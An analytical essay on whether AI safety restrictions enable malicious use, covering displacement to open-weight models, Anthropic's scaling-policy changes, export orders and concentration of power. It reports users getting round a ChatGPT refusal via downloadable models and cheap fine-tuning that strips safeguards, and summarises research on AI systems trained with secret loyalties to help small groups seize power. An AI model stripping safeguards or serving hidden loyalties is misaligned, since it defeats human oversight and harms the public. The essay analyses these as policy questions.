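# Do safety restrictions on AI make malicious use easier?

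## What is restricted, and how a restriction could backfire

A safety restriction is a limit that AI developers or governments set, for the sake of safety, on what AI systems will do, who may use them or sometimes whether anyone builds them at all. Many of these restrictions aim to prevent malicious use, the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, whether by criminals, states or the people who control the system. Critics argue that some restrictions make malicious use easier, either because users and capability move to less careful developers or because capability becomes concentrated among a few people or organizations that can abuse it. Supporters reply that even an imperfect restriction prevents some harm and delays more.

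In October 2025, a ChatGPT user asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), which links the account to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement, says the user came back at the end of the month and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user also wrote that teams in their province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese models that anyone can download, though OpenAI could not confirm this. CyberScoop's *Chinese group's ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* says the group had likely prepared the campaign with a different model. China's foreign ministry rejected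 the whole account as groundless, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI Reports Chinese Official Tried to Attack Takaichi* (2026).

So the refusal did not stop the campaign, though the campaign had little success. The YouTube videos that OpenAI traced had single-digit views, the most-seen meme on the art site Pixiv had 108, and by the user's count the platforms took down almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. Nobody knows whether a plan written by ChatGPT would have done better. OpenAI learned of the campaign only because the user returned to a service that it monitors. If the user had done all the work on a private machine, OpenAI could not have reported the campaign or banned the user's account.

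### The kinds of restriction

Most restrictions limit who can use an existing model and for what. The bluntest is to withhold public release. In April 2026 the developer Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model, which is unusually good at finding software flaws, only to selected organisations that defend or maintain critical systems. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names large technology and security firms among the partners, mentions more than 40 further organisations, and describes the aim as giving defenders a "head start".

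Two months later the company released a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards (measures that block or detect harmful use). According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, separate AI systems called classifiers screen for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and when one triggers, an older, weaker model answers instead. Anthropic says that it tuned the classifiers to be cautious, that they sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they trigger in under 5% of sessions. A small group of approved users can use Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, under an arrangement known as trusted access.

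Keeping a model closed is also a restriction. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone with the hardware can run the model and alter it, and no one can recall every copy. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or a partner, who can monitor the traffic and cut off an account. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use, through chatbots and paid connections for programmers, to releases that include the weights, the training data and the code.

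The developer also cannot make the safeguards permanent, because users can remove them by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples of their own. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which ten examples and less than $0.20 were enough. The experiment removed the safeguards from a closed model, through its developer's own fine-tuning service, as well as from an open one, so safeguards can be fragile in both kinds of model. The larger difference is that a company can notice the abuse of a closed model and withdraw access. Open-weight models generally escape central monitoring, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), which also refers to thousands of open-weight text models that people have tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

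Open-weight models are the obvious alternative for a blocked user, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the best of them only several months behind the best closed models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the risk from the largest open-weight models as concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running them takes money and expertise. But it also warns that a single modified copy can reach many users.

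Other restrictions apply to development. A developer may promise to pause training if the danger passes a certain level. The promise may hold whatever others do, or it may be competitor-contingent, meaning that it depends on what rivals do. Anthropic moved its policy toward the competitor-contingent kind in 2026. Governments can require a licence to build, or limit exports of the chips needed for training. Smugglers evade some of these chip controls. Gomes cites a network, broken up by US prosecutors, that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia processors in about eight months.

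Some restrictions limit both the use of AI and its development. Closed weights limit use, but they also deny other developers a base to build on. Anthropic uses classifiers to look for distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers, and this safeguard is meant to limit development elsewhere. Government orders can restrict either use or development. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) recounts that the company could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone, and that the government lifted the order nearly three weeks later. The models were already trained, so the order restricted use, whatever its legal label. OpenAI's first release of GPT-5.6, which was limited to customers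 the government had vetted, was also a restriction on use. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* (Conner, 2026) treats the resulting regime as licensing in practice, under a framework that the administration has not published.

### Two routes to backfire

A restriction backfires if it leads to more total harm than there would have been without it. One way this can happen is displacement, in which the restriction causes development, users or harmful activity to move to another developer. Displacement matters most when the new developer releases comparable capability with weaker testing, safeguards or monitoring. Little prevents this. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that a model one company considers too dangerous to release openly can be "freely published by another with minimal evaluation". Gomes expects severe limits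 on access, without a supervised alternative, to push people towards informal channels and providers outside Western regulation, where auditors see less.

The other way a restriction could backfire is through concentration, where fewer people can build or use the most capable systems. Those who keep access may abuse it, and outsiders would be less able to resist the abuse or even notice it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists a lower chance of concentrated power among the benefits of open models. It lists developers' lack of control over who uses the models, and for what, among the risks. Both the benefit and the risk exist because anyone can download the weights.

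Critics often complain of displacement and concentration together, but displacement requires good substitutes to be available, while concentration requires them to be scarce. A company or government cannot hold a capability alone for long if others can download an equivalent. Both complaints can be right only if they apply to different people or different times. For example, a foreign intelligence service may find a substitute in a week while a hospital's security team finds none, or a few organisations may hold an advantage for half a year and then lose it.

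### A simple account of the harm

A little arithmetic helps to separate the claims. It is illustrative, and nobody has measured the quantities in it. Let B be the harm that people do through the careful developer's model, and r the share of that harm which a restriction blocks. Some of the blocked users, a share s, find a substitute, and with it they do q times the harm they did before. The restriction then removes B·r of harm, and B·r·s·q comes back by another door. Two further terms cover effects beyond the blocked users: G is harm from capability that others build because of the restraint, and L is harm from defences lost. Altogether:

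Change in harm = −B·r·(1 − s·q) + G + L

If B = 1,000 units of harm, r = 0.6, s = 0.5, and G and L are zero, the restriction blocks 600 units and half of the blocked users switch. If their substitute is somewhat worse for their purposes (q = 0.8), they do 240 units of harm with it, and total harm falls by 360. If the substitute lets them do far more harm (q = 2.5), they do 750 units, and total harm rises by 150. Other values of s give the following changes in total harm.

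| Share who switch (s) | q = 0.8 | q = 1 | q = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −360 | −300 | +150 |
| 0.9 | −168 | −60 | +750 |
| 1.0 | −120 | 0 | +900 |

Since s cannot exceed 1, the first term can be positive only if q exceeds 1. If every blocked user switches to an equally harmful substitute, total harm only returns to its original level, so switching alone cannot make a restriction backfire. Anyone who claims that a restriction has backfired must show that substitutes are more harmful than the original (q), that restraint led others to build something dangerous (G), or that it weakened defenders (L).

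B should count only the harm that AI adds, which Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) calls uplift. Uplift seems to be growing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found no evidence that OpenAI's models had given attackers novel offensive capabilities in the cyber operations the company disrupted. Less than a year later, Anthropic described individuals running campaigns against many victims that would recently have taken a skilled team. The blocked share r is hard to observe. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models up to August 2026. The safeguards may have held, but Fable had been public for under three months, attackers had other models to use, and a company can count only the misuse it detects.

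The share who switch, s, should be weighted by harm. If one in ten blocked users switches, but that user accounts for nine tenths of the blocked harm, s is 0.9. The weighting matters because the people most likely to persist are also likely to be the dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues observe that many users lack the skill or incentive to strip safeguards from an open model, and that highly motivated users are the concern. A weaker model lowers q, as do the cost and effort of setting one up. Freedom from refusals, monitoring and bans raises q, and a user who moves over one refused request may then use the new model for everything else.

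G counts only what would not have been built without the restriction. Gomes points to DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company produced under severe hardware limits. Its release shows that chip controls did not prevent a strong model, but counting it in G would require showing that the controls caused it. G can also be negative, if rivals slow down too or have less to copy. L includes the loss when a security researcher's legitimate request triggers a classifier, and it was presumably largest during the June shutdown, when Anthropic's customers lost all access to both models. Trusted access is an attempt to keep L small, though it leaves the developer or the government to decide who counts as a defender. The formula only partly covers concentration. L can include the loss of outside checks on those who hold the capability, but abuse by the holders would need a separate term.

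### Achieving little and doing harm

When s·q is close to 1 and G and L are small, a restriction achieves little. That may be reason enough to drop it, since restrictions cost money and inconvenience honest users, but claiming that a restriction achieves little is much weaker than claiming that it backfires. Critics often have evidence for the weaker claim. Cody argues that the June order was hard to sustain because comparable capability remained available elsewhere, which is a point about s. Gomes cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools their organisations had prohibited. People do get round bans, then, but the survey does not measure whether this did more damage than open use would have. Gomes's central claim is that restriction may reduce visibility "without proportionally reducing risk", which allows that risk falls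 somewhat. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) goes further, warning that the limits on American models could hand Chinese rivals a victory in developing and selling competing ones. That is a claim about G, and it supports backfire only if the rivals' gain produces more malicious use.

The same comparison applies in reverse to decisions about publishing a model's weights. Bengio and colleagues describe a test of "marginal risk", which asks how much a release adds to the danger that existing models and other technologies already pose. If equivalents are already available, the release adds little danger and withholding the weights does little good. They caution that each release in a series can pass this test even though the series as a whole raises the danger substantially.

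### When the harm happens

The formula compares total harm without accounting for when it occurs. Suppose that B is 1,000 units a year, that r is again 0.6, and that substitutes take a year to appear, after which everyone switches with q = 1. The restriction eventually stops nobody, but it prevents 600 units of harm in the first year. If q is instead 1.25, each later year adds 150 units of harm, which cancels the first year's gain after four years. Whether the restriction was worthwhile then depends on how people used the first year.

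Defenders can do a good deal about software flaws with extra time. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of vulnerabilities previously unknown to the people responsible for fixing them. Once a flaw is patched, an attacker who later gets an equivalent model can't use it. The programmer Simon Willison, who was not among the trusted partners, judged extra time for them "a reasonable trade-off". The delay also gave Anthropic time to build the classifiers it released with Fable 5. Delay helps less with other dangers. A year's delay may only postpone a single catastrophic act, such as the release of an engineered pathogen, unless that year produces better screening of DNA orders or stocks of vaccine. Bengio and colleagues list such measures under societal resilience and find little concrete evidence of how well most of them work against AI-related harm.

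## The case that restraint hands the lead to less careful developers

What a delay is worth depends on what everyone else does in the meantime. People who hold the displacement view expect that if a careful developer holds back, the others will carry on, and the most capable AI will then come from whoever worried least about it. Their argument has four premises:

1. The total risk from AI depends on what all developers do, and no single developer controls it.
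2. Rivals will not stop because one developer stops.
3. The developers that carry on take less care than the one that stopped.
4. A developer that falls behind loses its ability to do useful safety research, along with its influence over other companies and governments.

People who make this argument conclude that a careful developer should keep up with its rivals, even if that means building systems it would rather nobody built yet. Most object only to unilateral restraint, and many would welcome rules that bound every developer.

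The claim about total risk is hard to dispute. A hospital that loses its records to ransomware is no better off because the attackers used another company's model. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without action from regulators. The developers who carry on may plausibly be less careful, since the developer most worried about a danger is the most likely to stop because of it. Developers that have advanced models can also study their safety more easily.

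### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic has acted on this argument more openly than any other company, by reversing its own position. In September 2023 it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined a series of AI Safety Levels with stricter security and safeguards at each level. The series was loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic (2023) committed to pausing training or delaying release if its models became more capable faster than it could put the matching protections in place. It also undertook to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to keep existing models available to its partners during one. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, presents the pause as perhaps the most notable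 part of a policy it was adopting "unilaterally".

In a footnote to the first version, Anthropic also said it would ignore other companies' models when measuring the risk from its own, to avoid a race to the bottom. Even if another company's model posed a catastrophic risk, Anthropic would not accept the same risk from its own. The company did reserve the right to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments.

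Anthropic broadened that exception in the second version of the policy, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. The last version before the change, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It provided for pausing a training run, withdrawing a released model and, as a last resort, deleting the weights. But under another footnote, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability, or was about to, without equivalent protection. The company reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to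 act.

By the end, the promise to pause was not quite unconditional, although many people thought it was. Williams and Freund think Anthropic failed to correct them.

Anthropic removed the promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The company attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others went on training and releasing models without strong ones, the least careful companies would end up setting the pace. The careful ones would fall behind, and could then do less useful safety research and less good for the public. The result, it says, could be a less safe world. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. It repeats the admission in version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026),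 which took effect in July.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still commits to the protections it already had, including classifiers against chemical and biological weapons work and controls against theft of the weights by ordinary criminals. The 2025 version also required defences strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing the weights, once a model could dramatically speed up AI research. The new policy makes those defences a recommendation for the industry instead. This may be the most concrete loss of protection against malicious use, because a thief who has the weights can also remove the safeguards.

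Before the change, Williams and Freund write, Anthropic started with strong protections and could weaken them if rivals did not match them. Now it starts with weaker protections and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. It sets out these commitments in an appendix.

Anthropic did add some checks. If it decides to go ahead partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must publish what it knows about those rivals, explain the benefits of proceeding and describe its efforts to get governments to act. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps govern the company, must approve the report, whereas ordinarily the chief executive and one designated officer decide.

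### The reasons Anthropic gave

When Anthropic (2026) announced the new version, it gave reasons that the policy itself barely mentions. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that it was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the results came in. Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and that the political mood had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, it doubted that it could meet the higher standards alone. It cited the research institute RAND, which describes its top level of security for model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

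This explains why Anthropic expected to miss its own standards, in which case the old policy would have required a pause. The displacement argument was the company's reason for thinking a pause would be worse than going ahead.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defends that step in more detail. He thinks the old policy was distorting the company's judgement. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to pause, possibly for years, so staff were under great pressure to find that none had. Karnofsky does not believe they made unreasonable calls, but he says he felt the pressure. He also rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by going ahead although both would do better if both held back. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity, because they would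 find it easier to raise money and recruit, while Anthropic would look alarmist. He adds that the leader in a race is usually the most credible party to propose a draw. He accepts that a unilateral pause might still be right one day, but doubts that anyone can write down the right conditions in advance.

Most of that is a prediction about how investors, officials and competitors would behave. In the complaint about distorted judgement, though, Karnofsky is describing something he saw. But that complaint counts against any promise that would require a very large sacrifice once triggered, and it would have some force even if all of Anthropic's rivals were careful.

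Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, but then it would have been tempted to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. The third option, which they prefer, was to drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

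They still see drawbacks. A pause would have credibly signalled that the company took the danger seriously, and might have prompted governments to act. A published report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies release would not have the same effect. They also note that eleven other companies have adopted similar safety frameworks, many modelled on Anthropic's, and worry that some will weaken their promises without publishing more in return. If that happens, the expectation that rivals would be careless will have helped to make them so, because a developer that abandons restraint gives its rivals a reason to take less care.

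### Older, national and financial versions

The argument is older than Anthropic's policy. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, summarises the blogger Scott Alexander's reasons against slowing down. The main one is an arms race in which people worried about AI safety mostly slow progress in the United States, while developers elsewhere go fast and decide how things turn out. Among companies, criticism would likewise mainly discourage the friendliest and most careful ones. Alexander's second reason is that coordination with the whole world looks extremely difficult, since some countries are "large, scary, and hard to talk to". The third is that campaigning for slower progress would antagonise the researchers who build AI. Many of them are friends of the safety community, and that friendship helps to ensure that AI companies take safety seriously.

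Grace disagrees with much of this and answers it at length. She also collects other objections she had heard, including that slowing down is futile because disaster would only come a few years later. That objection supports a weaker conclusion than Alexander's, which is that slowing down could make the outcome worse by letting the wrong side win an arms race. Delaying a disaster by a few years would, if anything, be a slight improvement.

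President Trump has made this argument about competition between countries. In September 2026, he played down the need for checks on AI development and said he did not want to give up the American edge over China, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He told reporters, "Whoever wins AI wins" (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026), and argued that winning would itself help to deal with the risks.

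This version of the argument replaces the careless company with a rival state. Trump's objection would stand even if a Chinese developer were as careful as an American one, because it concerns who ends up with the power. For malicious use, the relevant fear is that a hostile government would use its lead for surveillance, cyberattacks or war. That fear is a reason to keep the United States ahead, but it is not by itself a reason to oppose safeguards that barely slow development.

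The argument also assumes that China would not slow down if the United States did. That may be right, but the two governments have begun to talk. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that they had just held their first dialogue on AI. By November, Trump sounded more open to limits, according to the Reuters story *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). Talks are a long way from an agreement, but they make it harder to treat China's refusal as certain.

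Another version of the argument is about money. Safety testing uses staff and computing power, and a failed test can delay a release while engineers find the fault and retrain the model. Careful companies may also turn down profitable contracts. Investors who doubt that the tests are necessary will prefer a company that spends the money on capability. Better models attract more investment and help to build the next models, so a small gap could widen quickly. If this is right, ordinary care is enough to lose a company the lead, even if it never pauses development. Safety research could make things worse if it keeps producing recommendations that only careful companies follow.

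Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 looks like an example. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that the company barred the use of its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then cut its use of Claude and declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics say the agreement allows a wide range of military uses, including surveillance of Americans.

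Anthropic's refusal led at least one customer, the Pentagon, to turn to OpenAI within a day. Whether this increased malicious use depends on what the Pentagon does with OpenAI's models that it could not have done with Anthropic's, which cannot be determined from the contract alone. Claude also rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the refusal. Nobody has compared the revenue from new subscribers with the loss of government work, so we do not know whether caution costs a company more than it earns.

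### Achieving little, or making things worse

If total risk depends on every developer and rivals will not stop, one developer's restraint achieves little. These premises do not show that restraint backfires, and taken strictly, they count against that claim. If rivals do exactly what they would have done anyway, a pause does not cause them to build anything more, and it at least removes the pausing developer's own contribution to the risk.

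Even if rivals are careless, the pause is responsible only for harm they would not have done otherwise. It could cause such harm if users moved to a careless developer, or if that developer gained investors and engineers and built faster. The pause could also prevent safety research that would have made the careless developer's models less dangerous.

Suppose that a careful developer and a careless one have the same number of users, and that people do 100 units of harm a year with the careful developer's models and 300 with the careless one's. The careful developer then withdraws completely.

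| What happens after the careful developer withdraws | Total harm (400 before) |
|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 300 |
| A third of its users move | 400 |
| Half of its users move | 450 |
| All of its users move | 600 |
| Nobody moves, but lost safety research raises the careless developer's harm by 10% | 330 |

I have assumed here that users who move do harm at the careless developer's rate.

With these figures, restraint backfires if more than a third of users move to the careless developer. If none do, it backfires only if the lost research raises the careless developer's harm by more than a third. Pausing training is also milder than withdrawing models. Under Anthropic's 2023 plan, existing models would have stayed in service, so users would have left gradually as rivals released better ones.

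The premise about lost safety research is in tension with the premise that rivals are careless. Research makes a rival's models safer only if the rival uses it, and a rival that uses it is taking some care. Anthropic reports apparent influence of this kind, saying that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that some companies have since added classifiers against biological weapons. That is a good reason to want Anthropic to keep competing, but it makes those rivals look less reckless. The argument is strongest for rivals that are careless enough to be dangerous but still willing to copy good practice from a company they respect.

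Anthropic has moved from the weaker conclusion to the stronger one. In its 2025 footnote, it argued that holding back would achieve little because its own models would add little to a danger that others had already created. In version 3.0, it warns that pausing alone could make the world less safe, but it does not estimate there how many users would switch to rivals or how much rivals would speed up. It also does not apply the argument to every restriction. It still promises to keep its classifiers and access controls whatever its rivals do, presumably because it can keep them without falling behind.

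### Whose interest the argument serves

This argument warrants suspicion because it lets a company keep building and selling its most profitable products while regarding that as a public service. Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, told Axios that all the AI companies "succumb to the incentives". He blames them for the race because, in his view, they spent years stalling regulation when they could have pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. If he is right, the companies helped create the situation they now use as an excuse, in which rivals will not stop.

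Defenders can reply that a convenient argument can still be correct. Alexander was not running an AI company when he made his version of it, and Williams and Freund, who started out hostile to Anthropic's change, agree that the collective action problem is real. They can also point out that Anthropic's leaders have asked for limits on everyone, including themselves. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed. *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits* (Ingham, 2026) describes the appeal and the president's refusal.

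This is some evidence of sincerity, but not much. Calling for a collective slowdown commits a company to little until a government acts on it, and a limit that binds everyone may benefit the companies already ahead. Williams and Freund propose a more demanding standard. If Anthropic believes that only collective action can keep the risk low, it should push for strong regulation harder than almost anyone, and in March 2026 they judged that it was doing less than its own reasoning required. They also note that the company still sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and decides what to redact, with outside review required only in narrow circumstances. Anthropic therefore remains the main judge of whether its rivals are dangerous enough to justify going ahead, a comparison it refused to make in 2023.

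## The case that restrictions concentrate capability in hands that can abuse it

People who hold the displacement view trust the careful developer and worry about everyone else, but those who hold the concentration view also worry about that developer and any government that can give it orders. Their worry grows as a restriction succeeds in keeping a powerful model from the public, because the public then has to rely on the good behaviour of the people who still have it.

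### Howard's objection to controlling models

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research and teaching group fast.ai, made the argument at length in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (July 2023). He was responding to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and perhaps a licence to develop them. Many of its authors had ties to OpenAI or Google.

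Howard compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because no maker of either can guarantee that nobody will do harm with it. If a regulator demands that guarantee, developers can meet it only by keeping people away from the model itself and offering them a narrow service, such as ChatGPT. The developers' own staff still have the full model and can retrain it, study its inner workings and use it to build a better one, so their lead tends to grow. Howard thinks this gap could destroy a society if AI turns out to be as powerful as the regulators fear, but he expects licensing to do only modest damage if progress stalls.

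Anyone who wants power would then have a strong reason to get the full model. Governments and large companies could train their own, at a cost Howard put at around $100 million. Others could bribe or blackmail an employee, steal the weights, or work their way into a senior job at the company or the licensing agency. Law-abiding people would do none of this, so a school or small business would keep only the narrow service while criminals and governments got the full model. Howard can therefore claim both that the weights will leak and that power will concentrate.

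He would rather regulate what people do with AI. He suggests making them liable for harm, requiring them to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and securing places such as chemical laboratories. He would also let everyone have the models, because he thinks most people will use them to create and protect.

Howard partly fills a gap in the argument by listing causes of concentration that have nothing to do with safety rules, including Google's data, data centres and its own chips. Even without safety rules, few organisations could afford to train a leading model. A licence would add to these existing advantages, but only the added concentration counts against it.

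He also assumes that the public service gives limited access to a much more powerful model, which no longer describes every restricted model well. On one benchmark of scientific research tasks, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the public Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% and the restricted version, Mythos 5.2, scores 75.3%. The gap is far wider in the restricted fields. When Anthropic tested the first public version in June, without trying to evade the safeguards, its classifiers stopped the model from making any progress on hacking tasks. So the public gets nearly all of the model's capability for most work but much less for attack and defence, where an imbalance would matter most. Even approved customers use Mythos through a service, so only the developer has the abilities that worried Howard most, such as retraining the model.

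### Depending on a few suppliers

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes a similar argument about countries. He cites a 2024 count in which only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions, and only 30 of those had the processors that AI needs. China and the United States together had 49 regions with such processors, compared with 52 in the rest of the world. A ministry elsewhere can usually run a limited model on ordinary servers or send its data to a foreign company. Open-weight models partly solve this problem, because someone else has already paid to train them.

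If governments close off that option without offering another, Gomes expects the Global South to depend more on foreign suppliers, on top of the shift he predicts towards unsupervised use, where abuse is harder to see. He doesn't think falling prices solve the problem. The cost of running a GPT-3.5-level model fell more than 280-fold in about two years, but a country that rents a cheap model still cannot train its own, and its data passes through somebody else's platform.

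His case about dependence is good, but his case about malicious use is much weaker. The figures show who owns the hardware, and his examples of evasion are mostly smuggled chips and office workers using banned chatbots. He doesn't compare malicious use in countries with and without access to open models. He accepts that the weights that give a country independence also let users remove the safeguards, and calls the benefit and the risk "inseparable". He would prefer open weights with compliance checks built into the chips to unrestricted release, and he thinks that even restrictions could keep more people's use visible if they came with subsidised access to monitored cloud services.

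American companies had a similar argument in July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces it to the debut of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the leading American ones. Reports followed that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging the government not to restrict open models prematurely. Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI also signed.

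The signatories argued that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". If everyone relies on a few of them, whoever breaks into or corrupts one supplier can harm all its customers at once. They conceded that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified copies are hard to trace. Many signatories sell chips, cloud services or software that people use with open models, so they had an interest in the outcome. But OpenAI, which makes much of its money from closed models, also signed.

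Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign. Amodei replied in a company statement on 27 July that Anthropic had never sought a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed with the signatories that open models strengthen competition and give customers more control, but disagreed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while developing a defence would take years even in the best case. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and tighter controls on chips and on industrial-scale distillation.

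Amodei did not directly address the point about single points of failure, but the danger he put first also involves concentrated power. He fears that an authoritarian government will build the strongest models and use them for military domination or repression. He suggested that the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry. Neither publishing the weights of American models nor keeping them closed would prevent that. Both sides in July feared concentrated power, though the signatories were thinking of American suppliers rather than foreign governments.

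### How a small group could abuse its position

A coup normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom may refuse. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use their own unreleased systems, describes how advanced AI could let a small group manage without most of these people. In its hypothetical example, a company executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's next system and, without oversight, begin using it to gather power.

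Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that someone could build AI systems with secret loyalties, according to the summary in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). Such a system would appear to serve the law and the public while advancing the interests of a small group. An entire AI workforce could descend from a few compromised systems, so one act of sabotage could spread widely. Officials or foreign adversaries might plant the loyalty, but the three researchers consider the leaders of AI projects the greatest risk, especially if they have replaced their employees with AI systems loyal only to them.

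Put together, the route from a safety restriction to a seizure of power by insiders would run roughly like this:

1. A developer trains a model well ahead of anything available outside.
2. It limits access to a small group, perhaps for good safety reasons.
3. Leaders use the model in place of staff who might object or warn outsiders, and perhaps train a hidden loyalty into its successors.
4. Governments, companies and armed forces come to depend on those systems.
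5. The leaders use them to take power, or to make themselves impossible to remove.

Developers have taken the first two steps. Anthropic did so with Mythos Preview in April 2026, although it shared the model with outside organisations from the start. The remaining steps are a forecast. Employees can still check a developer by refusing orders or talking to the press, so the argument depends on AI making them dispensable.

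*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that even a lead of a few months could matter if growth accelerates. If two groups follow the same growth path a year apart and output doubles every year, the leader always has twice as much as the follower. But if output doubles in one year, quadruples in the next and grows eightfold in the year after that, the leader's advantage grows from two to one to eight to one. The leader might also make a temporary advantage permanent by seizing sources of power that nobody has yet exploited. Both arguments assume a very unusual period of growth and rivals who stay behind throughout it.

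A government could abuse a restricted model without a coup. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), which studies how civilians might lose control of a state that relies on AI, draws on research showing that democracies now decay more often because leaders expand their own powers than because soldiers overthrow them. Such a leader would ask a developer for a model without the usual limits. If the developer refused, the government could threaten its contracts or its freedom to sell, and would either get its way or find another supplier. The government could then use the model to watch critics and to do work that officials might have refused. It may in turn come to depend on the companies that run its systems.

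Scarcity would also benefit thieves, because a thief who takes the only copy of a much better model has something that the victims lack. Stealing a model that everyone can download gives no such advantage. Howard expected thieves to try this, and the risk is harder to dismiss now that Anthropic has dropped its commitment to defences against theft by hostile states. In these accounts, though, such a theft is still a forecast, and distillation is the better-documented problem.

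### Who has had access

Actual decisions about restricted models offer firmer evidence than scenarios. Anthropic's Mythos models have the fullest public record.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | 11 named partners and more than 40 other organisations | Anthropic |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries | Anthropic, after working with partners and the US government |
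| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Organisations that already had Mythos Preview | Anthropic, in collaboration with the US government |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | More than 100 US institutions | The US Commerce Department |
| 6 October | Mythos 5.1 and other models | Security teams that apply, at three levels of access | Anthropic |
| November | Mythos 5.2 | Vetted security and life-science organisations | Anthropic |

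The partners Anthropic named in April were the cloud companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; and Apple, Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It is sensible to begin with the organisations whose software everyone uses, but this also gave some of the world's most powerful companies early access to a tool their smaller competitors could not buy.

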